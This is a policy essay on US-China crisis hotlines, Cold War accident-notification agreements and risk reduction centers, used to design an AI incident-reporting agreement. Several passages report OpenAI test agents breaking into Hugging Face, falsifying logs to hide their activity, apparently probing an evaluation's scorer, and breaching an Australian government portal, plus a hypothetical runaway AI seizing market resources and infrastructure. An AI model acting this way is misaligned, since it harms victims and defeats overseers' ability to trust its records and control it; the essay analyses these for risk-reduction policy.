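The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998, two years after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. They set up a defense telephone link in 2008, after years of American requests, and added video in 2015. In 2016 they set up a line for cybercrime. The table, based on Freeman and McFarland, lists what happened when Americans tried to get through in a crisis.

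| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
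| 2020 | Chinese commanders feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, reassured his counterpart over the defense link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon | Beijing refused Austin's call over the defense link |

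Some of these cases provide little evidence about hotlines. The defense link did not exist in 2001, and the ambassador was trying to reach the ministry from inside Beijing. In 2016 nobody seems to have tried the link. The refusal in 2023 is a much clearer failure, because American officials believed the two sides had set up the link for that kind of incident.

Beijing also suspended several regular military talks after Pelosi's visit in August 2022, and President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts in November 2023. Freeman and McFarland find the same cycle in earlier crises, in which China cuts contacts when tension is highest and then negotiates over new ones to repair relations. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced another plan for military channels.

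### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Chinese procedure explains part of this record. In the Chinese system, information flows down more easily than up, and junior officials who talk to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland argue that, as a result, nobody will speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That fits the 12-hour wait in 2001 but fits 1999 less well, because China's leader himself refused the call, though he may also have wanted his colleagues' agreement first.

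Refusing a call can also be a deliberate signal. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a leader who quickly reassures the other side gives up some of that opportunity. In 2023 China's defense ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, which is a political reason rather than a procedural one. Many Chinese officials also suspect that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China.

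Ruhl puts more weight on habit, because he thinks the missile crisis gave Washington and Moscow a shared culture of crisis communication that Washington and Beijing have yet to build. In a 2020 Brookings memo, Rush Doshi observed that China also rarely uses its crisis lines with India, Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam, so its quarrel with the United States can't be the only cause. Doshi was cautiously optimistic at the time, partly because Xi had firmer control of the military than his predecessors and might let it talk more freely, but the calls of 2022 and 2023 still went unanswered.

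The 2020 exception is the most informative case. China's military took the call when it feared an attack and wanted to know American intentions. Participants in unofficial (track-two) talks had already passed its fears to the Pentagon. In 2023 the balloon was China's own, and Beijing had little to gain from discussing it. Both responses make sense if Beijing answers when it needs information and stays silent when it would have to explain itself. On an AI hotline, Beijing would then probably answer a call about an American system loose in Chinese networks, but Washington might wait days for an explanation of a Chinese system loose in American ones.

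### A hotline for AI incidents

In June 2024, Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed either a dedicated AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing hotlines, covering civilian as well as military systems. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous weapon in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's behavior is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to act together.

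The message about the stray weapon is a routine reassurance that a duty officer could send. The runaway system is probably the better case for a leaders' line, because it would need joint decisions that only political leaders can make. Neither government would be at fault, so neither would have much reason to refuse the call.

In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a dedicated military line for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He worries about automated cyber operations, in which one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity by itself and the other country might read the response as an attack and retaliate. A government could use the line to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other side treated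 it as deliberate.

The lack of a definition of an AI incident matters less for a leaders' hotline than some critics suggest. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a comment in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, likens a hotline without a threshold to "a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up". Its author thinks the 1963 line worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. But the 1963 memorandum contained no threshold either, and the leaders used the link mostly for conventional wars. Leaders can decide when a matter is serious enough to call. A definition matters far more for a duty to report, because officials have to apply that duty without asking a president each time.

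Speed is a more serious problem. The 1963 link cut out the hours that embassies spent on encoding and delivery, but people still had to read, translate and decide. If two automated systems trade attacks within seconds, the exchange will be over before either leader hears about it. A call can then affect only later decisions, such as whether to retaliate with missiles, and only if a person makes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A hotline needs some rule of this kind so that there is time for a message to affect the decision.

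Leaders may also have no reliable information to share. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the target had been a Chinese power company and Xi had called the White House on 14 July, the president could not have given him a truthful explanation. He could have said that his government was investigating, one of the messages Jiang has in mind, but Xi might not have believed it.

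For incidents like this, a technical desk would be more useful at first than a leaders' line. Engineers on each side could exchange log files, internet addresses and the times an agent was active, and check them against their own records. Such details are harder to fake than a president's assurance. The desk could also carry ordinary messages every week, so that both sides would have used it before an emergency.

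Chinese procedure would still constrain a desk, since a junior engineer in Beijing may be no freer to talk than a junior officer. Freeman and McFarland describe Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only system that can confirm receipt without a formal reply. A low-ranking official could then show that a message had arrived without committing the government to anything. This would help if slow procedure is the obstacle, but would do little if Beijing is silent on purpose. The 2016 cybercrime line is a discouraging precedent, because Doshi found in 2020 that the two governments seldom discussed cyber issues.

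The presidents of the United States and China have had a telephone link since 1998, so negotiators do not need to build another. They would do more good by agreeing on how, and how quickly, technical staff should pass a warning up to that link. The 1963 memorandum contained a simple version of this rule, which required each side to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

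## Reporting accidents: the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

The hotline let the American and Soviet leaders exchange messages but did not require them to. In September 1971, their governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, or Accidents Measures Agreement, which requires each side to warn the other about certain nuclear accidents, unexplained signals on its warning systems and some missile launches. Ruhl's 2024 proposal for an AI hotline also suggested an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement.

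### A by-product of the SALT talks

The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the two countries opened in November 1969 to limit long-range missiles and missile defenses. Both delegations were worried about accidental war, and they set up two working groups. One worked out what the two sides should tell each other after a nuclear incident, and the other looked for ways to improve the hotline. The groups had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971, according to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). The governments signed the accidents agreement and the hotline agreement in Washington on 30 September, and both took effect that day.

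The first limits on missiles came eight months after the accident agreement. The accident agreement restricted no weapons, so the two governments could probably have concluded it without the SALT talks. The talks helped mainly by keeping the officials who understood the subject in regular contact.

### The Soviet proposal about a third power

Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted more than an exchange of warnings. According to a cable of 30 April 1970 from his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, he asked for measures, some of them joint, against accidental and unauthorized launches. He also wanted to reduce the chance of war "through provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. An editorial note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970) quotes the cable.

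The fear was that one superpower might blame the other for a nuclear weapon fired by a third country. If a submarine in the Atlantic had fired a missile at Leningrad, Soviet commanders could not easily have told whose submarine it was. Patrol limits might have helped, because a missile from waters where the United States had promised not to send its submarines would more likely have been another country's. The limits would also have kept American submarines farther from Soviet targets, which Moscow presumably wanted anyway.

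Smith did not name the third party in his summary, but American officials thought of China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and China put its first satellite into orbit six days before Smith's cable, which showed that its rockets were improving. In June 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that Moscow's idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defenses to stopping third-country attacks. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the document list in the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The U.S. Department of State's *Index* to the same records also lists "provocative attacks" under China.

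Washington avoided anything that looked like joint action. In May 1970 it had Smith revise a draft statement so that it would not imply "joint systems" for dealing with accidental launches, according to a compilation in the National Security Archive (1973). Kissinger later complained to Dobrynin that a note Semenov had handed Smith at a concert "seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts, according to his account in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He expected no great difficulty with the technical means of notification but objected to the cooperative arrangements, which he thought would significantly change the postwar international order. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would drop it.

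In that conversation, Kissinger did not flatly refuse, but said a question of such political weight belonged at a higher level than SALT. He also used it to revive his own suggestion of a broader understanding between the two governments. Washington still had good reason to keep the idea out of the agreement. Joint action would have put the United States on the Soviet side against China, which Kissinger had secretly visited less than three months before the signing. NATO allies might also have feared that the superpowers were settling nuclear questions without them. The final text contains no clause on third-party attacks, and its preamble describes the agreement as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

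Negotiators on AI could propose a similar clause on joint action against reckless laboratories in other countries, to address Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system from a third country's laboratory. Such a clause would strain each government's relations with its partners. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Australia, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Those partners would not welcome a US promise to police their companies together with China. A duty to warn about one's own systems avoids this problem.

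### What the articles require

The official summary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, groups the agreement's duties under safeguards, immediate notices and advance notice of launches. The articles also differ in how much discretion they give the party that must act.

Article 1 requires each party to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary", so each government decides for itself what is enough.

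Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The weapon's owner must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage. Article 3 requires notice of unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, and of signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these events could create the same risk. Reporting them is awkward because it tells a rival that one's warning system cannot identify an object or may be under attack.

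Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond the launching country's territory toward the other party. This is the agreement's only notice requirement that does not depend on a party's judgment of the risk, but it is narrow. American test missiles usually flew from California to the Marshall Islands, and most Soviet ones came down on or near the Kamchatka peninsula, inside the Soviet Union. The article also sets no minimum notice period, and the two countries did not agree on one until their 1988 agreement on missile launches.

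Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents and obliges each party to act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation. A party "may" also inform the other or ask for information, but the other has no duty to answer. The remaining articles make the hotline the main channel for urgent messages, provide for consultations "as mutually agreed" and give the agreement unlimited duration.

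The agreement left Washington room not to report the false alarm of November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a training exercise as a real attack. The sensors had detected no unidentified object and nobody had interfered with the system, so Article 3 arguably did not apply. Article 5 allowed Washington to explain what had happened but did not require it to.

This much discretion was tolerable because each side had a selfish reason to report. That reason is weaker for most AI incidents, so an AI agreement would need to leave less to the reporting country's judgment.

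### Which AI incidents to report

Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said the two sides would use their talks there to work out how to warn each other about safety problems. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers his remarks in an interview on his return about human control of military AI, chip exports and trade, but includes none about rules for incidents. According to VOA, in mid-November the two governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

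A duty to report every AI incident would be useless because it would produce too many reports. Ruhl mentions that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, already has thousands of entries. Paul Triolo's trigger for reporting, unauthorized access to websites, would have much the same problem. Kyle Chan's trigger is serious harm, which would miss a quiet intrusion into a power grid.

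The 1971 agreement suggests another test for which AI accidents to report. Article 2 covers incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war, regardless of how much damage they cause, so even a warhead that exploded in an empty desert could qualify. For AI, the corresponding question is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. A faulty American system that shuts down an American hospital may be a disaster, but Beijing is unlikely to see it as an attack, whereas an American agent that enters a Chinese military network might cause a crisis even if it changes nothing there.

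The word "mistake" is too vague for a duty officer at three in the morning, so a draft needs a list. A reportable AI incident could be an event in which an AI system under one country's jurisdiction acts outside its authorization and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It enters a government, military or critical-infrastructure network in the other country, whether or not it does any damage.
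- It causes death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service in the other country.
- It is still running beyond its operator's control and could reach the other country's networks.

This answers the questions Stephen Wu raised with AFP in The Straits Times. A stolen model would not count, because theft is not an act of the AI system. An AI-enabled intrusion would count if the system exceeded its instructions, but not if a hacker ordered it. A market crash would count if a runaway system caused it and the crash stopped payments in the other country.

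Spying is the hardest case. If an intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a foreign ministry and the agent goes on to damage a hospital, the agent has exceeded its authorization and the rule requires a report, but the agency's government would have to admit to the espionage to make one. The 1971 agreement avoided this problem because neither side hid that it had nuclear weapons. An AI agreement will therefore probably work best for commercial systems, whose mistakes a government can report without exposing its own spying.

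### A draft, clause by clause

The table pairs the 1971 articles with possible AI equivalents. The deadlines are illustrative.

| 1971 agreement | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Article 1: keep up safeguards, as each party deems necessary | Keep up the means to hold frontier AI systems within their authorization and to shut them down, as each party deems necessary |
| Article 2: report dangerous accidents immediately and make the weapon harmless | Report an incident on the list within 24 hours of learning of it, stop the system, and help the other side find and remove any copies |
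| Article 3: report unidentified objects and interference with warning systems | Report within 24 hours any apparently autonomous intrusion into one's own critical networks that seems to come from the other country |
| Article 4: announce some missile launches in advance | Announce 72 hours ahead any large test in which AI agents can reach the open internet |
| Article 5: avoid misinterpretation, and ask for information if necessary | Answer any question about an unexplained incident within 12 hours, even if the answer is that the cause is unknown |
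| Article 6: use the hotline for urgent messages | Use a technical desk for most messages and the leaders' line when command networks are involved |
| Article 7: consult by mutual agreement | Meet every six months to revise the list of incidents |

The safeguards clause is as weak as the original, and for the same reasons. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, and each would want the safeguards even without an agreement.

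The deadline runs from when the government learns of the incident, so it has little effect unless companies have to report incidents to their government. An early report will also be incomplete, so the draft could call for an update after 72 hours and a full account within 30 days.

A first notice should state what the system did, when it started, which of the recipient's networks it touched and whether it is still running. It should also state whether any person authorized the action, what the sender does not yet know, and whom to contact. The recipient needs these facts to protect itself and judge whether it is under attack. It does not need the model's weights, training methods or test scores.

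Keeping the notice short makes reporting more likely. In the earlier example, a revealing report harmed a government by 50 and a misread break-in harmed it by 100, so the government reported only if it put the chance of a misreading above 50%. If a short notice harms it by 10, that threshold falls to 10%.

### Advance notice of training runs

Ruhl would extend Article 4's launch notices to major AI training runs and to the deployment of new military systems that use AI. He pointed out that a 2023 executive order required American companies to notify their own government of such runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

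Missile launches are a weak parallel for AI training runs. A missile test is visible from outside and looks much like the start of an attack, so a notice removes a specific fear. From outside, a training run looks like a data center using electricity, which nobody mistakes for an attack. A launch notice also tends to calm the recipient, whereas news that a rival has started its largest training run yet may lead the recipient to start a larger one. The recipient can check a launch notice by tracking the missile on radar, but it can't easily check a notice of a training run.

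Ruhl's idea still has some merit. If a new model might be able to do dangerous things by itself, early notice would give the other government time to strengthen its defenses. But the most useful date to report would then be when the model gets access to the internet, which may be months after training begins. Notice of new military systems is closer to the 1971 agreement, since an unfamiliar drone that behaves strangely can look like the start of an attack.

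Large tests of AI agents are a better match for missile launches. The Hugging Face break-in happened during what VOA calls a safety exercise, and it would have looked like an attack to its target. Before a test, a government could give notice of the dates and the internet addresses the agents would use. If strange traffic arrived from one of those addresses, the recipient would know whom to call. But a government could also announce a test as cover for an attack. To make this harder, the announcing side could promise to shut the test down on request, which an attacker would be reluctant to do.

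### The draft and the incidents of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents can be used to test the draft. Nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

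Neither break-in would clearly have required a message to Beijing, because neither target was in China. The condition about runaway systems might have applied if some of the July agents were still running when OpenAI identified them and could have reached Chinese networks. Otherwise Washington would not have had to notify Beijing, although Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know.

If both targets had instead been Chinese, the breach of the health portal would have been reportable at once, even if the agent had damaged nothing, because the portal belongs to a government. Under Chan's test, it probably would not have been reportable unless it had caused serious harm.

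The draft might not require a notice if an incident like the Hugging Face one hit a Chinese company. A company that hosts AI models is not a government body and may not be critical infrastructure, and the agents might have stopped by the time OpenAI found out. Yet hundreds of foreign agents attacking one company and hiding their tracks is the sort of event that a government would take for a deliberate operation. The list therefore needs a fourth condition that covers coordinated intrusions by many agents, whatever the target.

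Even with that change, the date of the notice would depend on when the 24 hours began. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Event that starts the 24 hours | Date | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 11 July | 12 July |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 16 July | 17 July |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 21 July |

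Nobody could have met the first deadline, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. Washington could have met the last one, but only eight days after the attack ended. The victim's side knew sooner, so in the imagined case the first message would be a Chinese question, sent on about 17 July under the equivalent of Article 3. Washington would have 12 hours to reply. It would probably say that it did not know, and it could then ask American laboratories to check their tests. That might have brought the discovery forward by a day or two. If the agreement had relied only on the responsible side to report its own accidents, Beijing would have had to guess for the whole period.

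### Whether the other side would believe the message

A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident is evidence only if governments make that claim less often after attacks than after real accidents. Suppose that China detects 100 American intrusions, half of them accidents and half attacks. Washington claims accident after 90% of the accidents and, because it loses little by lying, after 60% of the attacks. China then hears 45 true claims and 30 false ones, so a claim of accident should raise its estimate of the chance that an intrusion was accidental only from 50% to 60%, which is hardly enough to stop a crisis.

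Now suppose that Washington sends evidence which honest senders can supply 80% of the time and attackers can fake 10% of the time. China receives 40 genuine files and 5 forgeries, and the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 40 in 45, or 89%. In general, the odds of an accident after a message are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{accident})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{attack})}$$

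The fraction is 1.5 for the bare claim and 8 for the evidence. A more solemn assurance from a higher official would barely raise the 1.5, since an attacker's officials could give the same assurance.

The times and addresses that a technical desk would exchange are good evidence that a file is real, especially if they include some that Beijing has found but not made public. But an attacker would know them too, so evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. Test plans would help if the laboratory had deposited a tamper-proof copy with a neutral body before the test. Signs that the same agents had also attacked targets in the sender's own country, as they did at Hugging Face, would help too. An attacker could arrange either, but only with planning and some sacrifice.

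Fulfilling the Article 2 duty to render the weapon harmless also provides evidence that the incident was an accident. A state that destroys its own stray missile in flight gives up whatever an attack would have gained. A government that shuts down the AI agents and helps the victim remove them gives up similar gains, and the victim can see the result on its own machines.

The falsified logs at Hugging Face show the risk of relying on records that the agents themselves can alter. A government might pass on a false log in good faith, and if Beijing noticed the error, it would reasonably suspect a lie. Records kept by network operators and the victim are safer. Outside investigators can also help, but they need time. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on the July attack on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation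 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Such a finding would be strong evidence of an accident, but it would come too late for the first days of a crisis.

Once evidence is expected, its absence counts against the sender. In the same example, honest governments fail to supply the file in 10 of their 50 cases and attackers in 45 of theirs, so a missing file lowers the chance of an accident from 50% to 18% (10 in 55). Drawing that conclusion on the first day would be unfair, because even an honest government may have nothing to show yet. If only 20% of honest senders and 5% of attackers can produce a file that day, a missing one lowers the chance only to about 46%. The staged deadlines matter because they let the recipient know how much evidence to expect and when.

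Even odds are also a generous assumption. On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If Washington starts with only a 20% belief that a Chinese intrusion is accidental, Beijing's word alone raises that to 27% and the evidence raises it to 67%. Suppose retaliating for an accident would do Washington 100 units of harm, and letting a real attack pass would do 50. Washington should then hold back if it thinks the chance of an accident is above one in three. Starting from 20%, it would need the evidence to do so, though Beijing's word would be enough at even odds.

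## Permanent message centers: the 1987 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The 1971 agreement created no office to send or receive the accident reports it required. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to handle official notices day and night. The centers went on to handle notices under a series of new agreements, and they kept operating after several of those agreements collapsed. They are the closest Cold War model for the technical desk that an AI incident channel would need.

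### From the Nunn–Warner plan to the 1987 agreement

The idea came from Congress, where a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed in 1983 that centers keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023) reports that the staff would also have stayed in touch during acts of nuclear terrorism and held a voluntary dialogue on each country's nuclear doctrine and forces. Some early proposals went further and put American and Soviet officers in a single crisis center.

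Tension in autumn 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and the Able Archer exercise alarmed Moscow, helped the senators' case. On 26 September the Soviet warning system also falsely reported five American missiles, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert, but this stayed secret for years. Nunn and Warner sponsored a 1984 Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to have experts discuss the idea, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September 1987.

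The signed agreement was much narrower than the senators' plan. The centers would pass on notices that other agreements required, but they would not manage crises or debate doctrine. According to CIA reports on the talks, the American delegation had offered several roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on sticking to nuclear matters. Those reports come from one side, but they fit the Soviet habit of guarding information about conventional forces. They also cast doubt on the suspicion of some American commentators that the Reagan administration had shrunk the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. The cut mattered less than these critics thought, since two members of the working group had written in 1986 that most of the work would be technical and would take place before any crisis.

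The agreement gives no reason for having two national offices instead of a joint one. The practical objections to a joint office were probably that, in a crisis, officers sharing a room would watch each other's reactions, and neither government would let its people speak freely there.

The idea of a joint center returned once, in June 2000, when the United States and Russia signed a memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. There, 16 Americans and 19 Russians, with 62 Russian support staff, would share data from both countries' missile-warning systems around the clock. The center never opened. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to President George W. Bush's preference for missile defense and to disputes over funding, liability and taxes. Two offices that exchange faxes avoid those disputes because nobody has to work in the other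 country.

### Inside a center

Friedersdorf (1988), in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*, sent the full text of the 1987 agreement to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Each party controls and staffs its own center in its own capital. The United States put its center in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its center in the Ministry of Defense. Representatives of the centers meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers are working, and either government can leave the agreement with twelve months' notice.

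The agreement's first protocol lists what the centers must transmit. In 1987 the list had two entries, both for missile launches that the agreements of 1971 and 1972 already required the parties to announce. The parties can add to the list by agreement. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of good will, and all messages stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. These provisions let the centers grow for decades without a new founding treaty.

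A second protocol, on equipment, calls for two satellite circuits, one on each side's preferred system, and fax machines of the same make and model at both ends. At 4,800 bits per second, the machines would have taken about a minute to send a typed page that compressed to 300,000 bits. Security devices mixed each message with random data from 5¼-inch floppy disks, which each side supplied to the other through its embassy, much as with the hotline's paper tapes. A separate text line let the operators type to each other to arrange a transmission. The United States supplied the equipment and the Soviet Union paid for it.

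Each center writes in its own country's language, and the American staff translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies that need them. The messages follow formats that negotiators agreed on beforehand. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call such notices "in essence preauthorized" because senior officials approve each format once, and watch officers can then use it without asking permission each time. Operators also test the line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end, so they would notice a fault within an hour on average.

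### One launch notice from planning to receipt

The launch agreement of May 1988 shows how the system works. The older rules had left gaps, according to the narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. The 1971 agreement covered only launches in the other side's direction. The 1972 naval agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft, but the warnings did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. In 1982 Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches, but Moscow at first refused to separate such steps from a full arms treaty. In May 1988 Washington suggested signing the launch rule alone, and the foreign ministers signed it by the end of the month, three years before START, the treaty it came from.

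Suppose the US Air Force plans to fire an unarmed missile from California toward the Marshall Islands on 10 March. The notice would travel roughly like this:

1. The Air Force gives the State Department's center the planned date, the launch area and the place where the test warheads should come down.
2. A watch officer enters these in the agreed format. The impact area can be a circle, with the coordinates of its center and a radius that the American side chooses.
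3. At least 24 hours before the launch, the center sends the notice in English to Moscow, where an operator confirms that it has arrived.
4. The Russian staff translate it and pass it to the officers who monitor the missile-warning system.
5. When the system detects a launch from California, those officers compare its origin and direction with the notice.

A notice stays valid for four days, counting from the announced launch date. The center doesn't have to send another message if the launch is canceled or postponed to a date within that period, but it must send a new notice if the launch is postponed beyond it.

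For a launch from a submarine, the sender names only the quarter of the ocean, or the sea or bay, that the missile will come from. This is enough to explain a launch that warning systems detect but not enough to find the submarine. The recipient also doesn't have to trust the sender much, because a false test notice would do little to disguise an attack. A single missile on the declared path would be a very ineffective way to start a nuclear war, and a missile on any other path would not match the notice.

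### Traffic and added duties

The centers handled 1,800 messages in their first year, about five a day, under the INF Treaty and the launch agreement. By the tenth anniversary the American center had sent and received 15,000 notices under nearly 20 agreements, including some unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2021 the American center became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the 2022 figures below.

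| Agreement | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,561 | 36 |
| New START (limits on US and Russian strategic weapons) | 891 | 1,182 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 77 | 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile launches and policies) | 66 | 114 |
| Two US–Russian treaties on underground nuclear explosions | 8 | 8 |
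| Service and miscellaneous messages | 10 | 2 |

That makes almost 5,000 messages, or about 14 a day. Launch notices under the 1988 agreement have no separate row, and the center may have counted them under New START.

In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software, senior security officials would get a direct phone line, and the risk reduction centers would handle formal "inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern" (quoted in Bidgood, 2019, *Risky Business*). The center in Washington also exchanges cyber notices with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Governments first used that system to report on the SolarWinds hack in late 2020.

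Cyber notices are rare. From 2017 to 2022, the American center counted 26 cyber messages, sent and received, under the Russian and European arrangements combined, while New START alone produced 12,892 messages. The best-known use of the Russian link came in October 2016, when the Obama administration reportedly used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The link could deliver this protest about a deliberate operation, but it could not make Moscow admit anything.

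To the extent that the cyber channel is a precedent for AI, it is a discouraging one. The two governments had a working link, trained staff and many incidents to discuss, but they communicated little.

### What continued after 2022

Russia stopped implementing New START on 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States kept sending its own notices until June, hoping that Russia would resume. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In 2022, the American center handled 2,089 messages under the three bilateral treaties in the table, and all but 16 were for New START, so most of the two countries' regular business through the centers has ended.

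The launch notices seem to have continued. Russia's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that it was still sending them, and in November 2024 Russia notified Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The State Department confirmed in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement did not depend on New START. Alberque and colleagues conclude that both sides have complied since the treaty expired, because neither has accused the other of a breach. The lack of accusations is weak evidence, since both governments keep most compliance information secret, but no public information contradicts the conclusion.

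A 1989 agreement that requires 14 days' notice of one major strategic bomber exercise a year also remains in force. Alberque and colleagues conclude more generally that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last while broad and intrusive ones fail. That seems right, but modest agreements may also last because they ask so little that a government would gain nothing by breaking them. An agreement can last for that reason without preventing any wars.

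### Whether routine traffic builds trust

Defenders of the centers say that daily contact in quiet times prepares the two sides for a crisis. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov make this case but concede that the public evidence is thin. A large number of notices does not show that the risk of war has fallen. Gottemoeller and Zhukov rely on two episodes.

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level. The Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the center saying that the alert was not directed at Russia. The episode shows that the center worked as a backup and could handle a message that no treaty required. It is weak evidence about trust between enemies, because relations were good at the time and President Vladimir Putin was the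 first foreign leader to call Bush that day.

In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off Russia's warning system, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes deciding how to respond. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry of the launch, but the notice never reached the defense ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian center, which sits inside the defense ministry, would have delivered it. This is plausible, though the incident is better evidence for routing notices carefully than for exchanging routine messages.

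However, exchanging routine messages does not guarantee that a country will send an urgent one when it needs to. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan before it crashed. The two countries had military hotlines and had exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992. But according to Alberque and colleagues, India used none of its hotlines and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later.

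Routine traffic probably keeps the equipment and staff in working order and assures the recipient that a message really comes from the other government. But a long record of accurate notices adds little evidence that an unusual one is true, because a government planning to deceive its rival would keep its routine notices accurate until the day of the deception.

Researchers could at least measure the practical benefits. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly the centers translate a notice and get it to the right agencies. Unannounced drills would be more informative, because they would show how long an unusual message takes to reach someone with authority to act on it.

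### Hosts and staff for an AI center

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. That model is weak because it depends on meetings, which Beijing suspended in 2022. A message center would let the two governments communicate between meetings, though Beijing could stop answering its messages too.

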